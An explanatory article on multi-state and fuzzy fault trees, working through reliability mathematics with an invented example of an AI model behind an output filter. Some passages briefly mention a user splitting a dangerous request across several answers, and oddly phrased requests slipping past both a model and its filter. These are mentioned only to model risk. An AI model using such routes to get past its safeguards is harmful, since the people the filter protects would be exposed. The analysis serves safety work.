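# Multi-state and fuzzy fault trees for AI failures that come in degrees

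## How fault trees work and what they assume about failure

A fault tree is a diagram that traces an unwanted event, such as an airliner crash, back to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. Engineers use fault trees to find the weak points of a design and estimate how likely it is to fail. In an ordinary fault tree, each failure either happens or does not, and each has a known probability. Multi-state fault trees allow a component to be degraded as well as working or broken. Fuzzy fault trees let the analyst replace an unmeasured probability with a fuzzy number, which covers a range of values and often comes from an expert's verbal estimate, such as "fairly unlikely". Both extensions matter for AI because the errors of learned components (those trained on data) tend to come in degrees. For example, a chatbot's answer can be slightly harmful, or an image detector can find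 a pedestrian but draw the box half a metre too far to the left.

*Quantum Fault Trees and Minimal Cut Sets Identification* (2024) dates the method to 1962 at Bell Telephone Laboratories. Engineers there developed it to analyse a ballistic missile, according to Ruijters and Stoelinga's survey *Fault tree analysis* (2015). Early in the Apollo project, an estimate gave such a low probability of mission success that NASA turned away from quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident of 1986, according to the agency's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* by Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002). The nuclear industry took up the approach sooner, after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and its American regulator published what became the standard manual, the *Fault Tree Handbook* by Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981).

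### Events, gates and cut sets

The Dutch city of Utrecht has an underwater camera at one of its locks. Anyone watching the video online can ring a virtual doorbell when fish are waiting, and the lock operator can also watch the video directly. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) uses this "fish doorbell" as a small example. The top event, the unwanted outcome at the root of the tree, is that the lock fails to open. The three basic events at the bottom are that the electricity fails, the public fails to ring, and the operator fails to act. The analyst gives each basic event a probability and does not break it down further.

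Gates connect the bottom of the tree to the top. An AND gate passes a failure upwards only if all of its inputs have failed, and an OR gate does so if at least one has. In the Utrecht example, the public's failure to raise the alert and the operator's failure to do so are inputs to an AND gate, because either of them can raise it. The loss of the alert and the loss of electricity are inputs to an OR gate, because either loss keeps the lock shut.

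The structure function is the rule that gives the state of the system from the states of its components. With 1 for "failed" and 0 for "working", the rule for the lock is:

lock fails = electricity fails OR (public fails AND operator fails)

The result is 0 if only the public fails and 1 if the electricity fails too. In the numerical form Ruijters and Stoelinga give, an AND gate returns its smallest input and an OR gate returns its largest.

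A cut set is any set of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. The doorbell has five, but three include an unnecessary event, such as the public's failure on top of a power cut. The other two, a power cut alone and the public's failure together with the operator's, are the minimal cut sets. Analysts care more about this list than about the drawing. A minimal cut set with one member is a single point of failure, and Stamatelatos and colleagues advise particular suspicion of sets made up of failures of identical parts, since one manufacturing defect could disable all the parts.

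Trees with only AND and OR gates are monotone, meaning that improving a component never makes the system worse. Most systems, though not all, behave this way. Ruijters and Stoelinga mention a plant that can explode if its safety valve fails while the pump is working, but never if the pump is broken.

A fault tree also covers only one top event and the causes that the analyst thought realistic. Analysts of the Minuteman missile drew three trees, for an inadvertent programmed launch, an accidental motor ignition and a faulty launch. Vesely and colleagues thought these three gave an overview of the whole system.

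### From basic events to a probability

Once each basic event has a probability, the gates turn into arithmetic. If the inputs of a gate are independent, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then:

AND gate: p = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

OR gate: p = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The AND formula is the usual product rule for independent events. The output of an OR gate avoids failure only if every input does, so its probability of failure is 1 minus the product of the inputs' probabilities of not failing.

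Dang, Peterseim and colleagues (2025) use a road trip as an example in *Fuzzy Fault Trees*. The trip fails if both the phone and the car fail, and the car fails if either its engine or its battery does. The failure probabilities are 0.8 for the phone and 0.1 and 0.4 for the two car faults. The OR gate gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.46 for the car, and the AND gate gives 0.8 × 0.46 = 0.368 for the trip.

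A common shortcut is to add up the probabilities of the minimal cut sets. Here that means 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for the phone with one car fault and 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 for the phone with the other, or 0.40 in total. This is too high by 0.032, the probability that all three things fail, because the sum counts that case twice. The error hardly matters for good hardware, which has tiny failure rates, but it grows as failures become common. Ruijters and Stoelinga note that for ten independent cut sets of probability 0.1 each, the shortcut gives a failure probability of 1, while the true figure is 0.65. Learned components can have error rates around 0.1, so the exact formulas are safer for them.

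### Three assumptions

All of this rests on three assumptions: each event happens or does not, its probability is known, and the basic events are independent.

Stamatelatos and colleagues call the yes-or-no assumption intrinsic to the fault tree and give a good argument for it. People can disagree for years about whether an aircraft is a success, since it may fly high but carry too little, whereas nobody disputes that a crash is a failure. The argument works best for catastrophes, the subject of most fault trees. Partial failures are harder, and Stamatelatos and colleagues concede that a valve that opens partway is difficult to model because it could stop at any point.

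In the 1981 handbook, Vesely and colleagues show how the same fault can fall at three points on a scale of failure. A man driving to his office hopes to arrive at 8:30 but will accept 9:00. If his windscreen wipers stop working, it is a minor annoyance in clear weather, delays him within the accepted half hour in light rain, and makes him later than 9:00 in heavy rain. To draw a fault tree, an analyst has to pick a point on that scale and count everything beyond it as failure. The NASA handbook therefore recommends explicit criteria. If a cooling system needs two of its three pumps to run for 12 hours, the top event is that two pumps fail to start or to keep running for that time. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, analysts get this definition wrong surprisingly often, which makes everything below it in the tree wrong too.

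It is reasonable to assume known probabilities for valves and pipes, which fail in large numbers and leave records. Vesely and colleagues report, from an earlier reactor safety study, that active parts such as relays generally fail more than once in 10,000 demands and that passive parts such as pipes are often a hundred to a thousand times more reliable. In other cases the data may be missing or the experts may disagree, and Dang and colleagues give both as reasons why the assumption can be unrealistic. The analyst can still rerun an ordinary tree with other values to see how the result changes. In the road trip example, lowering the phone's probability from 0.8 to 0.5 lowers the top event's probability from 0.368 to 0.23. Rerunning the tree identifies the inputs that matter, but it does not show which of the two values is more credible.

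Of the assumptions, independence causes the largest errors when it is wrong. Dang and colleagues defend it as standard, arguing that the gates capture all the dependencies. This is partly right, since an analyst can draw a power supply shared by two computers as a basic event that feeds both. But the calculation must then treat it as one event. Ruijters and Stoelinga take the extreme case of an AND gate whose two inputs are the same event, with probability 0.1. The correct probability for the gate is 0.1, but the product formula gives 0.01.

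The defence fails for shared causes that the analyst left out of the tree. Stamatelatos and colleagues consider three redundant components, each with a failure probability of one in a thousand. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability 10⁻⁹. If 1% of failures instead come from a cause that affects all three, such as a flaw that inspectors missed, the joint probability from this source alone is 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵, ten thousand times higher. The joint probability of two dependent events is the probability of A times the probability of B given A, and the 1981 handbook tells analysts to word the inputs of an AND gate in that way when one failure changes the conditions for the other. This matters for AI because an oddly phrased request that gets past a model's training may get past its safety filter too. Multiple states and fuzzy numbers do not by themselves account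 for this dependence.

### Three meanings of "60% failed"

An engineer who calls a filter "60% failed" could mean three things. Suppose the filter has ten harmful answers to screen. She may mean that it has a 60% chance of missing each answer completely and otherwise blocks it, so about six get through whole. She may mean the degree of failure, with the filter removing only 40% of the harmful material from every answer, so all ten get through in part. Or she may mean how sure she is that the filter has crashed, based on an alarm in the logs. Then either all ten answers get through or, if the filter is working, none do.

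The expected amount of harmful text that passes is 60% in each case, which is why people can switch from one meaning of the phrase to another without noticing. But the remedies differ, because more testing would settle her belief about the crash but wouldn't improve a filter that removes too little.

An ordinary fault tree deals with the chance of failure. Multi-state trees address the degree of failure by giving each component a short list of states between perfect and useless, with a probability for each. Fuzzy methods address both the degree of failure and belief about it, using the same notation for both, which has caused much confusion. Their basic tool is the membership grade, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how far something belongs to a set with no sharp boundary. Dang and colleagues illustrate two readings of it with the fuzzy number "approximately 0.3". A value's grade can express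 how closely that value resembles 0.3, or how much one trusts that the unknown quantity equals that value.

Reading a fuzzy grade as resemblance suits degrees of failure, while reading it as trust suits belief. For example, an answer might resemble a harmful one to grade 0.6. In a fuzzy fault tree, trust usually concerns the failure probability, such as whether it is nearer 0.05 or 0.1. The engineer's hunch is simpler because it concerns the crash itself, so an ordinary probability can express it.

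### An AI model behind a filter

The following example is invented, and so are all its numbers. A harmful request reaches an AI model, and an output filter stands between the model and the user. Each of the two can be in one of three states, where 2 is full performance, 1 is degraded and 0 is complete failure. (This numbering runs the other way from the structure function above, where 1 meant "failed".)

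| State | What the model does | Probability | What the filter does | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | answers safely | 0.90 | blocks the whole answer | 0.80 |
| 1 | answers partly harmfully | 0.08 | removes only the worst part | 0.15 |
| 0 | answers fully harmfully | 0.02 | lets everything through | 0.05 |

The filter's states describe how it would handle harmful text, even when the model produces none. The two components are assumed to be independent.

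In the binary fault tree for this example, the top event is that harm reaches the user. Below it, one AND gate connects two basic events, "the model fails" and "the filter fails", which together form the only minimal cut set. But the table has three rows and a basic event has only two values, so the analyst must decide whether state 1 counts as failure.

If the tree treats only complete failure as failure, state 1 counts as success. The model fails with probability 0.02 and the filter with probability 0.05, so the top event has probability 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, or one harmful request in a thousand. If the tree treats any shortfall as failure, state 1 counts as failure. The model then fails with probability 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10 and the filter with probability 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20, so the top event has probability 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, or one request in fifty.

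The second figure is twenty times the first, even though the model and the filter are the same. Changing the cut-off for the model multiplies the figure by five, and changing the cut-off for the filter multiplies it by four. An analyst who is strict about one component and lenient about the other would get 0.004 or 0.005.

Both main readings may misclassify some answers. The lenient one leaves out a fully harmful answer from which the filter has removed only the worst part, though the rest may still be dangerous. The strict one includes a partly harmful answer that has lost its worst part and may no longer be able to hurt anyone. An analyst could draw both trees, and Stamatelatos and colleagues do recommend several trees when an analysis has to cover a spectrum of consequences. The two results differ by 0.019, which is the probability that both components fall short without both failing completely.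 Sorting those cases into mild and serious ones requires a rule for how each combination of states affects the user, and a structure function with only the values 0 and 1 can't express that rule.

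## Systems and components with more than two states

To sort those cases, the structure function has to accept and return more than two values. Wood (1983), in *Multistate Reliability*, mentions a power station with one of its two turbines under repair. The station still produces part of its rated output, and neither "working" nor "failed" describes that. In a multi-state system, the states run from 0 to some top value M. With n components, the structure function φ is written:

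system state = φ(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Here xᵢ is the state of component i. For the AI model and its filter, M and n are both 2, so φ is a table with nine entries.

The first work on such systems concerned fleets that mechanics keep going by swapping parts. In Wood's example, one aircraft has a damaged tyre and another has a dead radio, and moving a working part from one to the other leaves the fleet with one aircraft that can fly. Each part either works or doesn't, but the fleet can be in many states. Most of the general theories, which allow components to have several states too, appeared in the late 1970s. *Multistate Reliability Models* (El-Neweihi and Proschan, 1978) surveyed them and called the two-state model a "gross oversimplification" of many real situations. The theories place different conditions on the function φ.

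### The worst component and the best component

A series system works only if all its components work, and a parallel system works if at least one does. If 1 means "working" and 0 means "failed", the state of a series system is the minimum of its components' states, and the state of a parallel system is the maximum. The same formulas apply when components have more than two states, so a series system is as good as its worst component and a parallel system is as good as its best.

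The fault-tree gates swap formulas because a higher number now means better performance instead of failure. An AND gate, which describes a parallel system, becomes a maximum, and an OR gate, which describes a series system, becomes a minimum.

Most systems mix the two. Barlow and Wu's *Coherent Systems with Multi-State Components* (1978) defines the state of such a system as the state of the worst component in its best minimal path. A minimal path, the counterpart of a minimal cut set, is a set of components just large enough to keep the system working. The fish lock in Utrecht has two minimal paths, the electricity with the public and the electricity with the operator. Suppose the electricity is in state 2, the public rings late (state 1) and the operator is away (state 0). The worst component is in state 1 in the first path and state 0 in the second. The better of these is 1, so the lock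 opens late.

This definition lets an analyst keep an existing fault tree. To find out whether the system is in state j or better, she counts every component in state j or better as working and evaluates the ordinary tree. Repeating this for each j gives the exact state. But the same tree has to hold at every level, which Wood calls "very restrictive". Barlow and Wu's definition can't represent his example of a system of three components with states from 0 to 3, which needs one component at 1 or better for level 1, two at 2 or better for level 2, and all three at 3 for level 3.

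### Three axioms

El-Neweihi, Proschan and Sethuraman (1978), in *Multistate coherent systems*, started from conditions that a reasonable system should meet instead of from a formula. Their axioms are:

1. The structure function is monotone, so improving a component never makes the system worse.
2. Every component is relevant at every level. For each component and each state j, the other components can be in states such that the system is in state j when this component is, and in some other state when it isn't.
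3. If all components are in state j, the system is in state j.

The state of any system that obeys these axioms lies between the minimum and the maximum of its components' states. This follows from the first and third axioms alone. Suppose every component is lowered to the level of the worst one. The system cannot have improved, by the first axiom, and is now in the state of that worst component, by the third, so it must have been at least that good before. Raising every component to the level of the best one shows in the same way that the system is never better than its best component. A series system is therefore the worst arrangement of a given set of components, and a parallel system is the best.

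The first axiom rules out little unless the states are numbered in order of usefulness. Wood proved that an analyst who can number the system's states freely can make any system monotone by giving each combination of component states its own number. He therefore requires a higher number to mean a more useful state. The three outcomes for the chatbot's user meet this requirement as long as everyone agrees which answers are more harmful.

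### How much the definition matters

For two components with three states each, Barlow and Wu's definition allows only the series and parallel systems. El-Neweihi and Proschan put the number under the 1978 axioms at more than 12, but a direct count gives 11. The first and third axioms fix three of the nine values of φ and leave 64 ways of filling in the other six. The second axiom then forces φ(0,1) to equal φ(1,0) and φ(1,2) to equal φ(2,1). If the first two values are both 0 and the second two are both 2, φ(0,2) and φ(2,0) can each take any of three values, which gives nine systems. The series and parallel systems bring the total to 11.

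One of those nine adds the two states, subtracts 1, and limits the result to between 0 and 2. A perfect component paired with a failed one gives a degraded system, whereas the minimum would give a failed system and the maximum a perfect one.

Griffith (1980), in *Multistate reliability models*, weakened the second axiom to require only that raising a component from one state to the next improves the system in at least one situation. El-Neweihi (1980), in a later survey also called *Multistate Reliability Models*, illustrates the difference with a system whose state is the average of its two components' states, rounded down. This natural way to score a system meets Griffith's condition but fails the 1978 axiom, because a component's middle state always gives the same system state as one of its other states. For example, if the other component is in state 1, the system is in state 1 whether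 this component is in state 1 or 2.

Griffith reported that his condition fits more real systems and keeps all the earlier mathematical results. It allows 32 of the 64 tables, up from 11. He also studied a still weaker version, which requires only that each component make a difference somewhere between complete failure and full performance. That version allows 62 tables, and in each of the two it rejects, one component has no effect on the system.

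*Component Relevancy in Multistate Systems* (El-Neweihi and Proschan, 1983) lists six versions of the axiom, each weaker than the one before. One of its examples is a two-component system that is perfect if both components are perfect, failed if both have failed, and degraded otherwise. Many warning lights with green, amber and red settings work this way, but the 1978 axioms exclude such a system.

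The argument over relevance matters little to someone drawing a fault tree. The relevance condition exists to make theorems hold, and an analyst can leave out a component that never matters. The third axiom has larger practical consequences. Barlow and Wu's systems satisfy it automatically, and Griffith's do because he confines them between the minimum and the maximum.

### States on a continuous scale

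Some failures have no natural steps. The misplaced box around a pedestrian can be off by any distance, and dividing that distance into three states is the analyst's choice. According to Wood, Postelnicu was the first to extend the theory to continuous states, in 1970, with components and systems that take any value from 0 to 1. Ross's *Multivalued State Component Systems* (1979) allowed any non-negative values, with the system's state given by any function that never decreases when a component improves. Baxter's *Continuum Structure Functions* (1986) returned to the range from 0 to 1 and required only the same kind of function, with a value of 0 when all components are at 0 and 1 when all are at 1.

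The continuous theory is closer to the ordinary fault tree than it looks. Block and Savits (1982), in *Continuous Multistate Structure Functions*, showed that a continuous system amounts to a stack of yes-or-no systems, one for each cut-off t. Each asks whether the system's state is at least t, and adding up the answers over all values of t recovers the state:

φ(x) = ∫ [1 if φ(x) ≥ t, otherwise 0] dt, for t from 0 upwards

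In general, the yes-or-no system can differ from one cut-off to the next. Under the continuous form of Barlow and Wu's definition, it is the same at every cut-off except that all the thresholds are scaled up or down together, so halving the state of every component halves the state of the system.

Baxter found another property that distinguishes that definition. If the system is at level 0.5 and no component could get worse without lowering the system's level, then every component is at either exactly 0.5 or 0. A component at 0.9 therefore cannot make up for one at 0.4. In practice, components often do compensate for each other in this way, which is the main reason to look beyond minimum and maximum.

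Boedigheimer (1992), in *Customer-Driven Reliability Models for Multistate Coherent Systems*, found that continuous states lead to "an overwhelming number of calculations" and recommended a moderate number of discrete states as a compromise. Three states are enough to show where the maximum rule works and where it fails for the AI model and its filter.

### The nine pairs

The AND gate between the model and the filter makes them a parallel system, so the maximum rule applies:

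| Model | Filter | System (maximum) | What reaches the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | a safe answer |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | a safe answer |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | a safe answer |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | nothing |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | a partly harmful answer without its worst part |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | a partly harmful answer |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | nothing |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | a fully harmful answer without its worst part |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | a fully harmful answer |

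The table contains both binary trees from the previous section. The strict tree, which treats any shortfall as failure, counts the four pairs with a system state below 2 as failures, while the lenient tree counts only the last row. The maximum rule puts the three pairs on which the trees disagree into a middle state, which is better than calling them all failures or all successes.

It also treats those three pairs as equally bad, which is harder to defend. If removing the worst part of a partly harmful answer makes it harmless, the system should be in state 2, which is better than the state of either component. The maximum cannot produce that result, and the third axiom rules it out.

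The problem arises because the two scales measure different things. State 1 of the model describes a text, while state 1 of the filter describes how much of a text it removes. Taking the larger number makes sense only if equal numbers mean equal protection, and nobody checked this when numbering the states. The third axiom depends on the same equivalence. Wood and Boedigheimer both let each component have its own number of states. If the model had five states and the filter three, the components could never all be in state 4, because the filter would have no such state.

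An analyst who believes that the two partial protections add up can change that one entry from 1 to 2. The new table has a simple formula, the sum of the two states with a ceiling of 2:

φ(x₁, x₂) = min(2, x₁ + x₂)

The capped sum also settles a disagreement over whether the third axiom follows from the other two. El-Neweihi and Proschan had written that it does not. Murtza, Ahmed and colleagues (2016) remarked that it does in *Towards the Formal Performance Analysis of Multistate Coherent Systems using HOL Theorem Proving*, where they checked properties of series and parallel systems by computer. The capped sum satisfies the other two axioms because it is monotone and each component is relevant at every level, since the system copies a component's state when the other component is in state 0. But two components in state 1 put the system in state 2, which violates the third axiom, so El-Neweihi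 and Proschan were right.

### Partial failures that add up

Harm can add up across several answers, just as protections can within one. Suppose a user splits a dangerous task into three requests, and each answer that gets past the filter is partly harmful. The components are now the three answers, all in state 1, and the system is the conversation. If each answer supplies a different third of the instructions, the user ends up with all of them, and the conversation belongs in state 0. The obvious rule is to take the minimum of the answers' states, since one fully harmful answer is enough to make the whole conversation fully harmful, but here the minimum is 1.

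The minimum, the maximum and any combination of them always return one of their inputs, so none of them can give 0 here. The weaker versions of the relevance axiom don't help either. As long as a system may not be worse than its worst component, three answers in state 1 cannot produce a 0.

Dropping the third axiom solves this. Wood's "monotone structure function" has to be monotone, return 0 when every component has failed, and return the top state when every component is perfect. For two three-state components, 136 tables meet these conditions, compared with 64 under the first and third axioms. The third axiom therefore rules out 72 tables, more than half of the total. In 36 of them, two degraded components make a failed system, and in the other 36 they make a perfect one.

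Without this axiom, a system's state is not guaranteed to lie between the states of its worst and best components, so Wood is wrong to say that none of the earlier results needs it. Other results hold without it. In 1983, for example, El-Neweihi and Proschan used monotonicity alone to derive the engineers' maxim that a spare for each component is at least as good as a spare for the whole system.

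A function that fits the conversation can count the partly harmful answers and compare the count with a threshold k:

- φ = 0 if any answer is in state 0, or if at least k answers are in state 1
- φ = 2 if every answer is in state 2
- φ = 1 in all other cases

With k = 2, this is the same as giving each partly harmful answer one point and each fully harmful answer two, then subtracting the total from 2, with a minimum result of 0. With k = 3, three partly harmful answers do as much damage as one fully harmful answer. Improving an answer never makes the conversation worse, so the function is monotone for any k.

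An analyst can still represent accumulation with ordinary gates, provided that the basic events refer to levels. For three answers and k = 3, the top event "the conversation is fully harmful" has four minimal cut sets. Three of them each consist of a single answer in state 0, and the fourth consists of all three answers in state 1 or worse. The minimum rule has only the first three, so accumulation adds one cut set. A conversation of 20 answers has 20 single-answer cut sets and 1,140 combinations of three, so the analyst would do better to use one gate that counts the answers in state 1 or worse. In either case, "in state 0" and "in state 1 or worse" are overlapping events, and the probability calculation has to account for the overlap.

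On a continuous scale, multiplication has a similar effect. Baxter considers a system whose state is x₁ × x₂ and which fails below some cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, two components at 0.7 both pass, but their product is 0.49, so the system fails. He concludes that components need a different cut-off from the system, and he sets it at the state where equally good components just keep the system from failing, which here is √0.5, or about 0.71.

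If the same rule held for a conversation, with 1 for a harmless answer, each answer would need a state of about 0.79 if there were three answers and 0.97 if there were twenty. So a standard that is strict enough for single answers can be too lax for long conversations. Multiplication may exaggerate the problem, because it treats every shortfall as adding to the harm. Three answers that repeat the same fragment are no more dangerous than one, and taking the minimum state would describe them correctly. The counting rule has the same weakness as multiplication, because its state of 1 doesn't record which part of the instructions an answer gave away.

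The value of k therefore has to come from people who know how users could combine the answers. Boedigheimer proposed asking the customer to name the boundary points, which are the combinations at which a change in one component would change the state of the system. This method does not assume a formula, and a program can convert the upper boundary into the lower one or the reverse. Three answers with three states each have 27 combinations, but the four cut sets above are enough to identify every fully harmful conversation. An expert could plausibly judge those four cases one by one, including whether three partial answers amount to a complete one.

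## Calculating the probability of each system state

The table of nine pairs gives the system's state for every combination of component states, but not how likely each state is. If the components are independent, an analyst can multiply the two probabilities in each row, then add the products for rows that lead to the same system state. This is easy with nine rows but impractical with a billion, so engineers use methods that avoid writing out every row.

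### One binary tree per level

Huseby (2025), in *Domination and multistate systems*, does for separate states what Block and Savits did for continuous ones, and splits the structure function into one yes-or-no function for each level j from 1 to M:

φⱼ(x) = 1 if φ(x) ≥ j, otherwise 0

Each of these is an ordinary structure function, so the analyst can draw an ordinary fault tree for the event that the system falls short of level j. The basic events take the form "the filter is in state 1 or worse". The trees give cumulative probabilities, and subtracting one from the next gives the probability of a single state m:

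P(system = m) = P(system ≤ m) − P(system ≤ m − 1)

The AI model and its filter need two trees. Under the maximum rule, these are the lenient and strict trees from the first section, so the analyst uses both instead of choosing one. The lenient tree gives a probability of 0.001 for state 0, and the strict tree gives a probability of 0.02 for state 1 or worse. The probability of state 1 is 0.02 − 0.001 = 0.019, which leaves 0.98 for state 2.

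Under the capped sum, which treats two partial protections as a full one, the system is in state 1 or worse if the model has failed completely and the filter is in state 1 or worse (0.02 × 0.20 = 0.004), or if the filter has failed completely and the model is in state 1 or worse (0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005). These cases overlap when both components have failed completely (0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001), so the correct total is 0.004 + 0.005 − 0.001 = 0.008. The OR formula for independent inputs gives 0.00898, which is 12% too high.

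### States that exclude each other

A component can be in only one state at a time, so the probabilities of its states should be added. If a filter is degraded with probability 0.15 and completely failed with probability 0.05, the probability that it is in either state is 0.20. Modelling the two states as independent basic events that feed an OR gate gives 1 − 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.1925 instead. This result is too low by 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.0075 because it treats the filter as able to be degraded and completely failed at the same time. The error grows with the probabilities. For a component that is degraded 40% of the time and failed 30% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.58 instead of 0.70.

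*Bayesian Networks for Dependability Analysis* (Portinale and Bobbio, 1999) describes the same problem for an electrical component that can fail open or fail short. A fault tree that treats the two failures as independent events is correct only if a non-standard gate stops them from occurring together. *A BDD-based algorithm for analysis of multistate systems with multistate components* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2003) keeps one yes-or-no variable per state but adds restrictions to the algebra that link the variables of each component. This makes the results correct but requires many variables, such as 60 for 20 components with three states each.

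### Multi-valued decision diagrams

A multi-valued decision diagram has one variable per component, with one value for each of the component's states. *Combinatorial Reliability Evaluation of Multi-State System with Epistemic Uncertainty* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2022) uses one diagram for each system state. The analyst puts the components in a fixed order and starts from the first. Each node represents a component and has one branch for each of its states. Every path ends at 1 if the system is in the state of interest and at 0 if it is not. Paths share a node when the result depends on the remaining components in the same way. Because a path takes only one branch at each node, it cannot put a component in two states.

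The probability at a node is the average of the probabilities at the ends of its branches, weighted by the probabilities of the component's states:

P(node) = p₀ × P(branch 0) + p₁ × P(branch 1) + … + pₘ × P(branch m)

For state 1 of the running example, the first node is the model. If the model is in state 2, the system cannot be in state 1, so this branch ends at 0. If the model is in state 1, the system is in state 1 when the filter is in state 1 or 0, which has probability 0.20. If the model is in state 0, the system is in state 1 only when the filter is in state 1, which has probability 0.15. The total is 0.90 × 0 + 0.08 × 0.20 + 0.02 × 0.15 = 0.019, as before.

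Analysts build larger diagrams from smaller ones. To join two diagrams with AND or OR, they compare the components at the top. If the components are the same, they join the matching branches. If not, they keep the component that comes earlier in the order and join each of its branches to the whole other diagram.

Yang and colleagues applied the method to the bogie, or wheel assembly, of a high-speed train. The bogie has eight components and 768 joint states, which they grouped into five system states. The diagram for the best state is a chain of eight nodes, since any fault leads straight to 0. The probability of this state was 0.93 after 100,000 kilometres and 0.02 after 800,000. The diagrams stayed the same because only the components' probabilities depend on mileage.

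A single diagram can also cover all the system states if it has an endpoint for each. *EVMDD-Based Analysis and Diagnosis Methods of Multi-State Systems with Multi-State Components* (Nagayama, Sasao and Butler, 2013) uses one for a town that gets its electricity from three power plants through a transformer. Each of the four components has three equally likely states, so there are 81 joint states. The town is completely dark in 29 of them, 27 in which the transformer has broken down and two in which it works at least partly but all three plants are down. The calculation visits each node once, so its running time is proportional to the number of nodes.

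### Universal generating functions

The third method replaces the diagram with algebra. According to Liu, Xiahou and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-state system reliability*, it goes back to work by Ushakov in 1986. Each component becomes a polynomial in which the exponents are states and the coefficients are probabilities:

model: 0.90z² + 0.08z¹ + 0.02z⁰

filter: 0.80z² + 0.15z¹ + 0.05z⁰

The letter z never takes a value. It only keeps each probability attached to its state. Ordinary multiplication of two polynomials multiplies the coefficients and adds the exponents. The universal generating function still multiplies the coefficients but combines the exponents with the structure function, which here means taking the larger one:

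| | Filter: 0.80z² | Filter: 0.15z¹ | Filter: 0.05z⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model: 0.90z²** | 0.720z² | 0.135z² | 0.045z² |
| **Model: 0.08z¹** | 0.064z² | 0.012z¹ | 0.004z¹ |
| **Model: 0.02z⁰** | 0.016z² | 0.003z¹ | 0.001z⁰ |

Adding up the terms with the same exponent gives the polynomial for the system:

system: 0.98z² + 0.019z¹ + 0.001z⁰

These are the probabilities from the two binary trees. A different structure function changes only the exponents. The capped sum counts two partial protections as a full one, so the term 0.012 moves from z¹ to z². This shifts 63% of the probability of state 1 to state 2, and the probabilities of states 2, 1 and 0 become 0.992, 0.007 and 0.001.

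The exponents can also be physical quantities. *A Multi-State Power Model for Adequacy Assessment of Distributed Generation* (2012) treats a solar generator's output as the product of two random quantities, one of which is the number of working modules, so it multiplies the exponents. *Reliability Analysis of Complex Multi-State System Based on Universal Generating Function* (2022) has an example with the structure function min(G₁, G₂ + G₃), in which the performances of two components add up and a third limits the total. The analyst can combine G₂ and G₃ first, collect the terms with equal exponents, and then combine the result with G₁.

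Working in stages like this makes the method fast, but the result is correct only if each component enters once. The Utrecht fish lock's electricity supply is in both of the lock's minimal paths. Combining the two paths as if they were independent would count it twice, so the analyst has to combine the public with the operator first and add the electricity last. Liu and colleagues also list as limits that the basic method requires independent components and exact probabilities, and that it describes a system in a steady state, not one that changes over time.

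### Minimal path vectors

All three methods start from a known structure function, which can be written compactly by listing the minimal path vectors for each level. A path vector for level j is a combination of component states that puts the system at level j or better. It is minimal if lowering any component's state would drop the system below j. Pascual-Ortigosa, Sáenz-de-Cabezón and Wynn (2020) point out in *Algebraic reliability of multi-state k-out-of-n systems* that these minimal path vectors are the lower boundary points that Boedigheimer wanted customers to name.

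Each vector lists the model's state first. The maximum rule has the minimal path vectors (2,0) and (0,2) for level 2, and (1,0) and (0,1) for level 1. The capped sum has the same vectors, plus (1,1) for level 2.

A minimal cut set of an ordinary fault tree lists the components that have to fail, but not how badly. A path vector gives the level at which each component must work for the system to reach a given level. For example, (1,1) means that two half-working protections are enough, and (2,0) means that a perfect model makes up for a filter that does nothing. The multi-state counterparts of cut sets are the best combinations of component states that still fall short of a given system level. For level 2, these are (1,1) under the maximum rule, and (1,0) and (0,1) under the capped sum.

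The vectors also lead to the probabilities. Under the maximum rule, the system reaches level 2 if the model or the filter is in state 2, so the probability is 0.90 + 0.80 − 0.72 = 0.98. The subtraction removes the double count of cases in which both are in state 2. With three vectors, the analyst adds the single probabilities, subtracts those of the pairs and adds back that of the triple. For the capped sum, this gives seven terms:

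0.90 + 0.931 + 0.80 − 0.855 − 0.72 − 0.784 + 0.72 = 0.992

The two terms of 0.72 cancel. Both refer to the case in which the model and the filter are in state 2, once as a pair of vectors and once as the triple. The net coefficient of each case is called its signed domination, and Huseby showed how to get it directly from the structure function. For two components in state 2, the formula is:

φ₂(2,2) − φ₂(1,2) − φ₂(2,1) + φ₂(1,1)

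Under the capped sum, the coefficient is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0, so the case contributes nothing. Under the maximum rule, the last term is 0 and the coefficient is −1, which is why 0.72 has a minus sign.

### The growth in joint states

Ten three-state components have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 joint states, and twenty have about 3.5 billion. The structure function determines how much this matters. Under the maximum rule, a generating function for twenty components never has more than three terms, so the calculation takes at most 19 steps of nine products each, or 171 products. A decision diagram for the same system has 39 nodes, not counting its endpoints, because it only compares each new component with the best state so far. For an irregular structure function of twenty components with three system states, the worst-case formula of Nagayama and colleagues gives an upper bound of about 194 million nodes.

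Calculating a probability from minimal path vectors can take more work than listing every joint state. *Algebraic and topological tools for the analysis of domination theory* (Pascual-Ortigosa and Sáenz-de-Cabezón, 2026) gives an example with four three-state components whose states have to add up to at least 4. The system has only 81 joint states, but it has 19 minimal path vectors, and adding and subtracting a term for every non-empty group of them takes 2¹⁹ − 1 = 524,287 terms.

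Their paper, dated 30 November 2026, reduces this work by translating the problem into algebra. Each path vector becomes a product of powers, so (2,1) becomes x₁²x₂. The signed domination becomes an Euler characteristic, which is an alternating count of the points, edges, triangles and so on that make up a shape. Algebraists already have algorithms for this. One finds a coefficient with at most 2ⁿ evaluations of the structure function for n components. Another builds a tree whose size is at most about 2ʳ for r minimal path vectors. The analyst can pick the algorithm with the smaller bound. In the example with 19 vectors, finding the coefficient for four perfect components takes at most 16 evaluations. The coefficient is 0 because four components in state 1 already reach the level.

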